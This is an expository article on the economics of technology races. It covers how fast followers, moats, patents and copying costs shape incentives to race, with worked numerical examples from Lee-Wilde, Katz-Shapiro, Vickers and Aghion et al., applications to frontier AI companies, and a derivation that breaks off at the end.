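# Fast followers, moats and the incentive to race for a technology

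## What first place is worth, and what a moat changes

In a technology race, each party spends to get a technology before its rivals because coming first is worth more than coming second. Drug companies race to patent compounds, states have raced to build weapons, and AI companies now race to train the most capable models. Economists began to model these races formally around 1980, mostly with patents in mind. In about the last ten years, researchers have returned to these economic models to study AI, where the technology may be dangerous and getting it sooner is not clearly good.

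How hard parties race for a technology depends on what happens after one of them gets it. A fast follower is a party behind the leader that can match the leader's technology soon after it appears, usually at lower cost. When there are fast followers, the leader has the technology to itself only briefly, so there is less reason to race for it. A moat is anything that stops rivals from copying the leader's advantage or competing it away, such as a patent, a well-guarded secret, or customers who find it inconvenient to leave. Moats make first place more valuable, so they may bring the technology sooner.

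This argument is awkward for anyone who wants a dangerous technology to arrive slowly, because strong security protects the leader's lead as well as keeping the technology from thieves. One objection is that a leader whose lead is safe can slow down, and that a close rival may be what makes a leader hurry.

### The value of first and second place

Let W be everything a party gains by coming first, and L everything it gains by coming second. Either may include military advantage or prestige as well as money, though money is the easiest to count.

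A party can judge from W alone whether the technology is worth developing at all. The gap, W − L, is what it gains by beating its rival, and so the most it should spend on the extra speed that would turn second place into first. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a paper on patent races as games played over time, describes this gap as a jump in the payoffs. A party that finishes a day after its rival instead of a day before loses the whole of W − L, so competition for a large first-inventor's premium takes the form of a race.

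Suppose a leader earns 10 a month while it is alone with a new product. Once a follower matches the product, each of them earns 2 a month. These figures are invented, but economic models commonly assume that a firm alone earns more than two rivals earn between them, as Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2019) do in *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development*. Two sellers undercut each other, so much of what the leader used to earn goes to customers as lower prices. If the product sells for 60 months, and we leave aside interest and development costs for now, each firm's total earnings depend on the lead time, which is how long the leader has the technology before a follower matches it.

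| Lead time | W | L | W − L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 × 10 + 36 × 2 = 312 | 36 × 2 = 72 | 240 |
| 3 months | 3 × 10 + 57 × 2 = 144 | 57 × 2 = 114 | 30 |

Cutting the lead time from 24 months to 3 reduces W by more than half and increases L by more than half. The gap between them shrinks to an eighth. It is always ten times the lead time, because both firms earn the same after the follower arrives, so it doesn't depend on the choice of 60 months. Each month cut from the lead time lowers the leader's payoff by 8 and raises the follower's by 2. The developer's appropriability, the share of the innovation's value that it can keep, falls accordingly.

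Once costs are counted, the follower can make more than the leader. Suppose developing the product costs 100 and copying it costs 20. A leader with 24 months alone on the market makes a profit of 212, and the follower makes 52. With only three months alone, the leader makes 44 and the follower makes 94, so each would rather let the other go first. Doraszelski (2008) showed in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* that easy copying can turn a race into a waiting game in this way.

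Followers save more than the cost of the research. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2026) lists what else they get for free: buyers who already understand the product, infrastructure the pioneer had to build, and knowledge of which technical approach works and what customers want. An established company with its own factories and distribution may do best by watching a new market and entering just as it starts to grow quickly. Microsoft is the usual example.

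### Kinds of moat

Patents are the obvious moat for protecting knowledge, but they work much less well than their legal form suggests. Teece observes in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* that rivals can "invent around" many patents at modest cost, and that patents are especially poor at protecting ways of making things. They do better with new chemical products and fairly simple mechanical inventions. Other laws can also raise the cost of copying. In the United States, an imitator of a biologic drug (a large, complex molecule, usually produced with living cells) may not rely on the original maker's clinical data for 12 years, so it has to run its own trials. Firms sometimes give up patent protection, as Tesla did in 2014 when it opened several hundred electric-vehicle patents to competitors.

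Secrecy can protect knowledge without a patent, but only if the firm can sell the product without revealing how it works. Coca-Cola does this with its syrup. Secrecy can't protect the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving certain planning problems, because anyone who has read the method can use it. Teece's best example is the catalyst that a petrochemical plant depends on. Its useful properties lie in its physical structure, so a rival can take it apart and still not learn how to make another.

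Security, like secrecy, helps stop outsiders from stealing or copying a technology. An AI company most needs to guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Even if the weights are secure, a rival can collect the model's answers and train a cheaper model on them, a technique called distillation. A company that sells access to its model can hardly avoid showing people those answers.

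Other moats keep customers from leaving. Lock-in means that users stay with a supplier even when a rival is as good, because switching is difficult or expensive. They may have adapted their own systems to the product, learned how it works, or signed a contract that makes leaving expensive. Network effects have a similar result when people want to use what everyone else uses. If the lead time in the worked example stays at three months, but the leader goes on earning 6 a month after the follower arrives while the follower earns only 1, then W is 372 and L is 57. The gap of 315 is wider than the 240 that a two-year lead produced without lock-in, so a short lead time is poor evidence that first place is worth little.

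A capacity moat comes from scale and hardware. A follower may know exactly how to make the product but lack the plant to make it cheaply or in quantity. In AI the main input is compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. A company needs it both for research and for serving customers. Lieberman doubts that buying up scarce inputs early gives a pioneer much advantage in practice, but he had inputs like raw materials and locations in mind, and advanced chips may be harder to get.

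Capacity protects whichever firm has it, even if another firm invented the product. The British company EMI brought the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973, lost the lead there within six years and had left the business by the eighth. IBM entered personal computers in 1981 with a machine whose design and parts were not considered advanced, and had shipped more than 500,000 of them by the end of 1984. Teece picked such cases to explain how innovators lose, so they don't show how often that happens. Lieberman points out that market records often have the opposite bias, because they begin with the first firm that succeeded and leave out the pioneers that failed before it. He adds that a pioneer may have done well because it was a capable firm, not because it was early. Both problems make W hard to measure in real markets.

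Learning from use falls between these groups because an advantage in customers becomes an advantage in knowledge. Cabral and Polak (2012) give the example of search engines, whose algorithms improve with the number of searches people make. A rival who copied the algorithm would still lack the traffic that keeps improving it.

The kind of moat a leader has matters a good deal when the technology is dangerous. Good secrecy limits how many parties have the technology, whereas lock-in affects only who gets paid and leaves the technology in the hands of everyone able to copy it.

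### Arrival, pausing and agreement

Arguments about moats and racing often treat three questions as one: how soon the technology arrives, whether a leader dares to slow down, and whether the parties can keep an agreement to slow down. The same moat can push the answers in different directions.

The direct effect of a moat is to make the technology arrive sooner. A party with 240 at stake has reason to spend far more on speed than a party with 30 at stake. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, concluded from a model of two rival firms that industry leaders will develop major innovations only if imitation is difficult. There is also some field evidence. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues cite a finding by Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman that more extensive patent protection substantially accelerates the introduction of new drugs across a broad sample of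 countries, though bringing a drug to market in one more country is a smaller step than inventing it. Moats also slow the technology's arrival, because a protected leader generates fewer spillovers, the knowledge that reaches rivals without payment, and followers have to find things out for themselves.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much the prize for leading speeds up AI development. The model covers development from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from one to the other. They would take 69 months under a common rule that set one research effort for all three to maximise their joint payoff. Part of the difference comes from the contest for commercial leadership. The rest comes from shared danger. A disaster would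 harm every party, whoever caused it, but each company counts only its own share of the harm that its speed may do.

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a published scenario, then set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make the companies race that fast. So the model cannot be evidence of how strongly real companies are driven to race. Its comparison with an extreme case is more useful. If every company published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, each company would bear all the danger that its own research adds, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave things out.

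Whether a leader is willing to risk slowing down depends on where the moat lies. In this version of the 60-month example, the clock starts when the leader could first launch, and the leader pauses for six months to make the product safer.

- If the rival is working independently and is 24 months behind, the leader still comes first. Its earnings fall from 312 to 252, so the pause costs 60.
- With the rival three months behind and no other protection for anybody, the rival launches first. The leader's earnings fall from 144 to 108, a cost of only 36, because first place was not worth much to begin with.
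- If the rival is three months behind and the first to launch wins a patent that holds for 24 months, the leader is shut out until month 27. It earns 66 instead of 312, and the pause costs 246.

A moat that keeps a rival far behind during development gives the leader room to be careful. When a rival is close and the winner's prize is large and protected, the leader risks losing a lot by being careful. Security can have both effects, because it can stop the rival from catching up and let the winner expect a long time without competition. A follower that can only copy is different because it has nothing to launch until the leader does, so a pause by the leader delays both of them.

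Danger changes the value of leading, because a leader that pushes on may lose everything. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that face a shared danger, which grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of safety work. When the danger is high enough, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither firm gains by changing only its own) where the leader goes some distance beyond what is safe, then waits for safety work or its rival to catch up. When the danger is low, both firms race.

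Each party to an agreement to slow down is tempted to carry on quietly and take first place, and the temptation grows with W − L. Moats therefore make an agreement harder to keep, while fast copying makes it easier, because rivals soon catch up with a cheat who gets there first. The kind of moat also affects how easily a party can find out that its rival is cheating. A patent publishes the invention and lock-in hides nothing about the technology, but secrecy hides a great deal. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing (holding development back to the speed of safety work) becomes harder to sustain if a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys the product, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Verification, which means checking that a rival is doing, or has, what it says, makes cheating easier to detect and can help even where the prize stays large.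 It also has to cover every party that matters. In Gan's model, when one company alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way.

Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Formal models give exact answers, each of which holds only under the model's assumptions about who can copy whom and what the winner gets. Laboratory experiments put people in a race and vary the prize, which is usually small. Past technology races had real stakes, but nobody can rerun them with a weaker patent or a faster follower. The AI industry prompts most of the present worry. Its companies keep much of their progress private, and the lead times between them are disputed.

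## Models in which rivals can copy the winner

Economists worried about copying before they had models of races. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) concluded that private firms would do less research than society would want.

Arrow starts from the premise that research produces information, which is hard to sell because it costs a lot to discover and very little to pass on. Anyone who buys it can reproduce and resell it, so the inventor may get a good price only once. Buyers also can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. An inventor who uses the discovery in-house instead of selling it may not be the firm best placed to profit from it, and rivals tend to learn it through its use and from employees who change jobs.

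Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow imagined tests showing that some metal resists high heat. In principle, every manufacturer that uses the metal for this reason owes the discoverer something, as do researchers who hear the news and test chemically related metals, and anyone who benefits from what those researchers find. No patent law could track all these debts, so real patents cover much less and the discoverer captures only part of the value. Patents reward basic research least, because its results are used mainly in other research.

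Arrow also gave reasons why firms do too little research that don't depend on copying. Research is risky, and nobody will insure a laboratory against failure, because an insured laboratory would have less reason to succeed. Information also costs nothing to reuse, so any price on it turns away people who could have used it. Even a firm with a perfect moat would therefore do less research than Arrow's ideal, and its findings would be used less. Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies not governed by profit and loss, would have to pay for some research. Such bodies may fund research even when everyone can copy the results, so easy copying mainly discourages research that firms do for profit.

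In Arrow's account, inventors have trouble keeping the value of their discoveries. A firm whose rival is working on the same invention also risks finishing second. That risk can push the firms' spending up, even above what they would choose if they could agree on it.

### A race for one prize

Glenn Loury in 1979, and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde in 1980, built the race model that much of the later work starts from. In Lee and Wilde's version, each firm spends x a year on research until one of them succeeds. A firm's spending determines its success rate, h. If h is 2 per year, a firm working alone would succeed after half a year on average. More spending raises h, but each extra dollar raises it by less than the one before.

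Let V be what it is worth to a firm to be in the race before anybody has won, and r the interest rate. W and L are the values of first and second place, as before, with the research spending counted separately. Then

r·V = h·(W − V) + h_rival·(L − V) − x

The left side is the interest that the firm would earn on V if it had the money in a bank. The right side is what the race pays instead. The firm has a chance h of exchanging V for W and a chance h_rival of exchanging it for L, and it pays x for as long as the race goes on. Rearranging gives

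V = (h·W + h_rival·L − x) / (r + h + h_rival)

The firm should raise its spending until the last dollar only just pays for itself. That dollar adds h'(x), the slope of h, to the chance of winning, and winning is worth W − V more than carrying on. So the best effort satisfies

h'(x)·(W − V) = 1

L, the payoff from coming second, doesn't appear in this condition, but it affects V, the value of being in the race. Because a firm may lose, a higher L raises V. That reduces W − V, the firm's gain from winning, so the firm spends less.

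Take two identical firms, an interest rate of 10 percent and h(x) = √x, so that doubling the chance takes four times the spending. The condition becomes W − V = 2h, and substituting this into the formula for V gives

W·r + h·(W − L − 2r) − 3h² = 0

Each firm's effort, h, is the positive solution. Either firm may succeed, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/(2h).

| W | L | Effort per firm, h | Expected wait (years) | V |
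|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.37 | 0.15 | 3.27 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.79 | 0.28 | 6.43 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 4.80 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.38 | 1.33 | 4.25 |

The prizes, the interest rate and the shape of h in this example are all invented, so the direction of the effect means more than its size. The first row shows a perfect patent. Giving the loser half as much as the winner nearly doubles the wait. In the third row, copying also cuts the winner's earnings, as it usually does, and the wait is more than five times as long as with the patent.

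Effort here depends almost entirely on the gap W − L. Prizes of 10 and 4 lead to an effort of 2.09, while prizes of 6 and 0, which have the same gap, lead to 2.03. These races are over within months, so interest hardly matters. In a slow race, delay itself lowers the value of the prizes, so the size of W matters too. If L rises by 1, W has to rise by h/(r + h) to keep effort the same. That is 0.97 in the first row and 0.63 in a numerical example by Doraszelski, where research takes years. If both prizes are growing, a slow technology can therefore arrive sooner even while the gap between them narrows.

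Doraszelski compares a race in which the loser gets nothing with one in which the loser copies at once, for free, and earns as much as the winner. Effort falls from 0.167 to 0.073, which lengthens the expected wait from three years to almost seven. If anything, this understates the delay, because each firm in the second race earns the full amount that only the winner earned in the first. If the two firms split that amount instead, the same equations give a wait of about ten and a half years.

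Doraszelski also calculated how long the two firms would take if they could coordinate and share the proceeds. With a perfect patent they would take almost six years instead of three, and with free copying they would take less than four instead of almost seven. So the competing firms move too fast for their joint profits under a patent and too slowly under free copying. The change from too fast to too slow comes where L overtakes V. While L is smaller than V, a rival's success makes a firm worse off, and the firm spends more when its rival does. Once L is larger, the firm gains from its rival's success and spends less when its rival spends more. L is already larger than V in the third row of the table, where L is 5 and V is 4.80, although first place is still worth more than second.

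### More rivals

*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum 1982) models firms that can change their spending over time and that all give up at a set deadline. Copying is free and immediate. Reinganum proved that a larger reward for the innovator makes every firm work faster, and that a larger reward for imitators makes every firm work more slowly until the deadline. Effort is highest when patents are perfect. Firms still do some research when copying pays exactly as much as winning, as in the last row of the table above, because they can't count on their rivals to succeed before the deadline.

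The effect of adding rivals depends on when firms pay. Loury assumed that each firm commits its whole research budget at the start. Another rival lowers a firm's chance of winning without lowering its costs, so each firm spends less. The innovation still comes earlier on average because more firms are looking for it. Lee and Wilde let firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins, and found that each firm spends more when a rival joins. Reinganum thought their assumption more realistic, since firms can and would stop, and got the same result under perfect patents.

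Copying can reverse this result, because when imitators share the rewards, each additional rival also reduces what every firm earns. Reinganum illustrates this with a market in which the innovator and the imitators each earn 4P/(n + 1)², where P is the value of a perfect patent and n is the number of firms. Using that market in the race above, with P = 10, gives the following results.

| | Two firms | Three firms |
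|---|---|---|
| Perfect patent, effort per firm | 3.37 | 4.01 |
| Perfect patent, expected wait (years) | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Free copying, effort per firm | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Free copying, expected wait (years) | 1.42 | 1.63 |

A third firm cuts the wait for the technology by almost half under a perfect patent but lengthens it under free copying. When copying is free, the first two firms reduce their combined effort by more than the third adds. Reinganum didn't claim that this always happens. The result depends on how fast the third firm erodes everyone's earnings, and a firm that brings in new customers would erode them less.

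### When each firm would rather come second

Real firms often start from different positions, and an established firm has existing profits to protect. Katz and Shapiro conclude that industry leaders develop major innovations only if imitation is difficult. Their argument relies on distinguishing two incentives to innovate. A firm's stand-alone incentive is what it gains from having the technology, compared with nobody having it. Its pre-emption incentive, which is W − L, is what it gains if it, rather than its rival, develops the technology.

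Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. The leader makes the product for 40 a unit and the follower for 50. A new process would cut the cost to 10 a unit for any firm that has it. If each firm chooses the output that maximizes its own profit, the process adds the following amounts to profits, before subtracting the cost of developing it.

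| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Rival copies at once: stand-alone incentive | 356 | 722 |
| Rival copies at once: pre-emption incentive | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody can copy: stand-alone incentive | 1,333 | 1,422 |
| Nobody can copy: pre-emption incentive | 1,778 | 1,589 |

When nobody can copy the winner, the leader has the most to lose by coming second, so it is willing to outspend the follower. Its stand-alone incentive is smaller, though, because the new process partly replaces profits it already makes. Arrow made the same point about monopolists, who gain only the difference between their new and old profits.

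When copying is instant, the innovation removes the leader's cost advantage, and the follower gains twice as much from it. If the process costs 500 to develop, the leader won't develop it. The follower might, for a net profit of 222, but the leader would then gain 356 at no cost. L therefore exceeds W once the development cost is subtracted from W. But if a minor innovation takes 2 off each firm's unit cost, the leader gains 32 and the follower 18 even when copying is instant, because the leader makes more units. This fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that leaders tend to develop minor innovations themselves. The example is much simpler than their model, which also lets the winner license the technology to the loser.

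When both firms would rather copy, they are in a waiting game. In the earlier example of a product that costs 100 to develop and 20 to copy, with a lead time of three months, the leader makes 44 and the follower 94. A waiting game can delay a technology that either firm alone would have developed at once. Dasgupta (1988) treated races and waiting games together in *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*.

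A firm that waits gives up interest on the 44 it could earn by going first, which at 10 percent is 4.4 a year. In return, it may gain an extra 50 if its rival goes first. Waiting and going first are equally attractive when the rival's chance of going first is 4.4/50, or 0.088 per year. The general formula is r·W/(L − W), where r is the interest rate, W is the payoff from going first and L is the payoff from following, with both payoffs net of costs. If both firms are equally reluctant to go first, the product appears after 5.7 years on average. The firms gain nothing from the delay, because each can expect only the 44 it could have had by going first on the first day.

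The standoff depends on neither firm knowing which will develop the product first. If both expect a particular firm to go first, that firm develops the product immediately and the other copies it. So easy copying may not delay a technology, especially when one firm clearly needs it more.

Raising the cost of copying shortens the time firms spend waiting for each other to go first. If the follower has to pay 60 instead of 20, it makes 54, and the average delay falls to about 1.1 years. At a copying cost of 70, both firms make 44, and neither has a reason to wait or hurry. Above 70, the leader makes more than the follower, so each firm wants to be first. This threshold equals the development cost of 100 minus the gap of 30 between first and second place. With a lead time of 24 months, the gap is 240, so the firms race even if copying is free.

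### The cost of copying

The model by Billette de Villemeur and colleagues centres on a dividing line of this kind. Two identical firms watch a market that grows unevenly, and each decides how large the market must be before it enters. The first to enter pays the full cost of innovation, and the second pays a cost of imitation, which can range from zero to a prohibitive sum. Reverse engineering, legal barriers and clinical trials all add to the cost of imitation, so the imitator may pay more than the innovator did.

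The market size at which a follower enters rises in proportion to the cost of copying, unless copying is so cheap that the follower enters immediately. A higher cost therefore gives the leader longer alone in the market. Firms rush to be first if the cost of copying is above a critical level, and below that level they fight a war of attrition, in which each waits and hopes to outlast the other. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014), an earlier version of the work, found that a higher cost of copying brings the product to market sooner and lengthens the innovator's lead. Customers get the product earlier but wait longer for a competitor to bring the price down.

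Racing can make firms enter a market much earlier. Suppose the market grows by a steady 5 percent a year and the interest rate is 10 percent. A firm with no rivals would wait until the market was twice the size at which the investment breaks even, because waiting delays the cost while the market grows. Two firms racing for a market that only one can have will enter as soon as the investment breaks even, about fourteen years earlier, since a firm that waited any longer would lose the market to its rival. This is the model's extreme case, in which nobody can ever copy the winner.

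Before anyone has won, firms' expected profits peak at the critical cost of copying, where they neither wait nor rush. With more protection than this, they compete away the larger prize by entering too early. Once a firm has won, it wants as much protection as it can get, and it can raise the cost of copying by making the product harder to take apart. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues found that firms would do better to agree beforehand not to do this, much as they do when they adopt an open standard. The economist Henry and a co-author studied such protection in a separate model and found that the kinds that earn the innovator most are generally expensive and don't protect very well.

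Market conditions shift the critical cost. A war of attrition is more likely when demand is growing fast and volatile, because the option to wait is then worth more, which makes up for the profit that a second entrant misses. The authors conclude that regulators should still keep the cost of copying above some minimum in such markets. In slow, steady markets, they see a case for making protection strong enough to start a race. They base their recommendations on the benefits to customers and firms, and so assume that introducing a technology earlier is usually better.

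Most medicines are easy to copy when no patent protects them. After India stopped granting patents on drugs in the 1970s, its companies made low-cost versions of medicines patented elsewhere. Vaccines are harder to copy because they come from living micro-organisms and the difficult parts of making them don't show in the final product, so a copier has to solve the production problems again. Wagner and Wakeman, whom the 2019 paper cites, found that companies launch drug candidates faster when more patent applications surround them, as one would expect from the model. However, companies may also file more patents on the drugs they most want to launch.

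The imitation-cost model leaves out uncertainty about research, because a firm that pays gets a working product immediately. It therefore fits the step from a known invention to a product better than the search for the invention. The Lee and Wilde model includes that uncertainty but leaves out market growth, which the imitation-cost model includes. In both models, easier copying delays the technology's arrival. Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar reach the same result with a model of experimentation, and conclude that patents reduce delays and encourage firms to experiment.

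### Danger, stages and unequal firms

None of these models includes a danger to others from the technology. In them, the right amount of research depends on the firms' profits, sometimes with customers' gains added, and a waiting game is a fault that a better patent system could correct. Estimates by Mansfield and colleagues, cited by Doraszelski, give this view some support. Across 17 industrial innovations, the median return was 56 percent for society and 25 percent for the firms. For a technology that might do great harm, the delay from a waiting game could be welcome.

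A shared danger does little to slow the race in the first table. If the first success, by either firm, causes an accident that reduces each firm's payoff by 3, then with a perfect patent first place is worth 7 and second place −3. The gap is still 10, and effort only falls from 3.37 to 3.34. The value of being in the race drops by nine-tenths, but a firm that stopped would still suffer the accident when its rival succeeded. The danger has a larger effect when copying is easy. With initial prizes of 6 and 5, the same accident cuts effort by about a fifth, from 0.60 to 0.48. This version leaves out the possibility that going slowly makes an accident less likely, which would give both firms another reason to hold back.

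The models also assume a single discovery with a single prize. Arrow had pointed out that information is a major input to research as well as its product, so a firm whose rivals can copy its work may be able to copy theirs. Katz and Ordover (1990) note that spillovers can increase a firm's research when rivals' results make its own work more productive.

Fershtman and Markovich (2006), in *Patents, Imitation and Licensing In an Asymmetric Dynamic R&D Race*, simulated two firms racing to finish a six-step project. One firm could do the first three steps more cheaply, and the other the last three. They compared several patent rules with a rule that let each firm copy every step as soon as the other finished it. Over a wide range of settings, free copying gave both the firms and their customers the most value. Each firm benefited from the other's strengths, and a firm whose work had been copied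 could expect to copy the other's work in return.

That result concerns value more than speed, and it depends on how hard the firms compete afterwards. In the main case a monopolist earns 900 and two rivals earn 400 each, so together the firms lose little by sharing the market. When competition cuts joint profits by more than half, as in the 60-month example, the firms have much less to share. Still, in a long project with many steps, copying may not weaken the incentive to do research, and it may save the firms from solving the same problems twice.

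Another convenient assumption is that the firms are equally good at research. In *Strategic R&D with Knowledge Spillovers and Endogenous Time to Complete* (Lukach, Kort and Plasmans, 2007), two firms choose how long to take over a project that cuts production costs, and the one that finishes later gets some of the other's knowledge for free. When the firms are about equally efficient at research, weak spillovers tend to produce a rush to finish first, and strong ones a war of attrition in which each firm waits for the other. When one firm is much more efficient, neither is likely. The more efficient firm almost always leads, and it sets its pace by weighing earlier profits against the extra cost of working faster. So the strategic effects of fast followers, whether they lead to a rush or a war of attrition, should be strongest between close competitors.

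Lukach and colleagues made the firms unequal in skill, but a firm can also be ahead because it started earlier or has had better luck. The Lee and Wilde model leaves out such leads, because a firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending. A firm that has worked for five years is no nearer to finishing than one that has just started and spends the same amount. In some models that let a firm build up a lead during the race, a close rival makes the leader work harder.

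## Models in which a close rival makes the leader work harder

To study the effect of a lead, economists had to change the Lee and Wilde race so that a firm could be part of the way to success. In most of the models they built for this in the 1980s, firms work hardest when they are level and ease off once one of them takes a clear lead. If these models are right, a follower that catches up quickly speeds up the race, whereas easy copying slows it in the models described so far.

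### How a small lead can end a race

*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) describes a race that Vickers designed with Christopher Harris. Two players take turns to move towards a finishing line, each can see where the other stands, and nothing depends on luck. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each player and a move of d steps costs d². Neither player would pay for a move of more than 10 steps, because 11 steps cost 121.

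If the leader is 9 steps from the finish line and the follower is 11, the follower can't profitably finish in one move. If it moves up to 5 steps away, at a cost of 36, the leader can finish at once for 81 and still make 19, and the follower loses its 36. Because the leader could sprint like this, the follower gives up at the start. The leader can then take nine one-step moves for a total cost of 9, ignoring interest.

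Players further back then race to be the first within 10 steps of the line. The same reasoning applies to that race and to the one before it, so one player usually gives up at the start, and it may be the one closer to the line. For example, a player who values the prize at 169 will pay for a move of up to 13 steps, so it can win in one move from 12 steps away. A rival who is 11 steps away but values the prize at 100 will not pay for an 11-step move.

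*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* includes a race in which a tiny head start decides the outcome even though discovery is random. Each firm works at one fixed speed, and its chance of a discovery grows with the time it has put in. The patent would repay one firm's research but not two firms'. A firm that starts a day late could still make the discovery first, but it will always have a day's less experience. If both carried on, the leader would be first to reach the point where staying in the race is profitable, and from then on it would never quit. The follower can work this out in advance, so it drops out immediately.

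A follower stays in the race if it has some prospect of overtaking the leader. It has one if research comes in stages of unpredictable length, because it may finish the current stage first, or if it can make progress unseen. In another model from the same paper, firms learn what their rivals did only after a delay. They can take one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Firms that are level take two steps per period unless the finish is far off. A firm one step behind sometimes takes two steps, in case the leader takes only one. A firm two steps behind quits, and the leader slows down. Halving the delay halves the gap at which the follower quits, so a leader that can watch its rivals closely needs only a very small lead to make them give up. A more valuable patent makes level firms keep taking two steps per period for longer, but it makes no difference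 once the gap is two steps.

### Races with uncertain stages

Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) splits the Lee and Wilde race into two equally difficult stages. The first firm to finish both gets the prize. The figures below reuse the earlier example of a perfect patent, with a prize of 10 for the winner and nothing for the loser.

| Position | Effort of one firm | Effort of the other |
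|---|---|---|
| Neither has finished the first stage | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| One has finished it | 2.01 (leader) | 1.26 (follower) |
| Both have finished it | 3.37 | 3.37 |

Effort still depends on how much a success would add to the value of a firm's position. When its rival is a stage behind, the leader's position is worth 5.99, so winning the prize of 10 would add 4.01. If the follower draws level, the leader's position is worth only 3.27, and winning would add 6.73. The follower's gain from its next success also rises, from 2.52 to 6.73, so both firms work much harder. If the follower gave up, the leader's effort would drop to 0.90.

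Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader always works harder than the follower and that both speed up when they become level. They couldn't prove that a firm eases off when it takes the lead. Weaker competition gives it a reason to slow down, but a firm that discounts future money also works harder as it gets closer to the prize. In most of their simulations the new leader sped up and the follower slowed down, as in the table. A leader therefore works less hard than it would if its rival caught up, though it may still work harder than it did before it got ahead.

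Vickers solved a model of a race with three stages and a zero interest rate. Each entry below is a firm's effort as a share of the prize's value.

| | Rival has 1 stage left | Rival has 2 left | Rival has 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm has 1 stage left | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
| Firm has 2 left | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| Firm has 3 left | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

A firm with one stage left cuts its effort by almost three-quarters if its rival is two stages behind instead of level. It even works less than it would with two stages left and a rival one stage behind, so here the distance to the rival affects its effort more than the distance to the prize. A firm with one stage left and a rival one stage behind wins about 80 percent of the time.

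Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, also found that leaders make more effort than followers and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Kassab and Xie (2025) saw leaders work harder than followers in a laboratory race, but another experiment, also called *Racing with uncertainty*, gave the theory only limited support.

*A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen, 1989), a draft he later abandoned, explains why level rivals try hardest. A level player can pull ahead or fall behind, so effort helps it both to take the lead and to avoid losing ground. A leader whose lead can't grow is only defending it, and a follower is only trying to draw level. This result depends on the follower having to draw level before it can lead. When Rasmusen let a follower jump straight into first place, effort in his model no longer depended on the gap.

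The stage models also assume that the effort a firm has put into an unfinished stage counts for nothing. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) let past research keep raising a firm's chance of success. The firm with more knowledge can then spend less, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. He compared four settings in which past work counts. In three of them, total spending for a given combined amount of knowledge is highest when one firm holds more of it than the other. So the claim that rivals race hardest when level is less general than the stage models suggest.

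Doraszelski's motivating case is the sequencing of the human genome. Celera Genomics entered in 1998 as the underdog against the publicly funded Human Genome Project, worked hard to catch up, and had a complete draft by 2000. Because Celera was chasing it, the public project had meanwhile sped up and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003.

### Innovation one step at a time

In many industries, firms keep improving their products after one takes the lead, whereas a patent race ends when somebody wins. Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers modelled this continuing competition in 2001 in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*. Each industry in their model has two firms, and the firm that is behind has to catch up before it can compete for the lead.

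Let π(ahead), π(level) and π(behind) be a firm's yearly profit in each position. The gain from pulling ahead is π(ahead) − π(level), and the gain from catching up is π(level) − π(behind). Competition mainly affects what firms earn when they are level, because equally good rivals can undercut each other's prices.

| | Ahead | Level | Behind | Gain from pulling ahead | Gain from catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
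| Fierce competition | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Soft competition | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Fierce competition gives firms with equally good technology more reason to innovate, because their profits are so low while they remain level. Economists call this the escape-competition effect. Fierce competition also gives a firm that is behind less reason to catch up, since catching up would only bring it into a price war.

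The overall effect of competition on innovation depends on how often rivals are level. When competition is soft, a firm that falls behind has good reason to catch up, so rivals are often level, and more competition would mostly make them innovate more to get ahead. When competition is already fierce, one of two level firms soon pulls ahead and the other is slow to catch up. Most industries then have a clear leader, and more competition mostly discourages the laggard. Innovation can therefore be highest when competition is moderate, so a graph of innovation against competition can be an inverted U.

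In 2005 Aghion, Nick Bloom, Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and Howitt reported such a curve for the patents of British companies between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by profit margins, but successful innovation also raises margins, so they used policy changes that altered competition for reasons other than innovation, such as privatisations and the European single market.

The same framework can show what fast followers do. Suppose that each level firm moves ahead at a rate of n times a year and a firm behind catches up at a rate of e, and that each pays half the square of its rate. The firm behind also gets the leader's technology for nothing at a rate of h, through leaks or reverse engineering. A leader can't get more than one step ahead, and firms care only about their average yearly profit. Their best efforts are

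n = √(h² + 2·[π(ahead) − π(level)]) − h

e = √(h² + n² + 2·[π(ahead) − π(behind)]) − h − n

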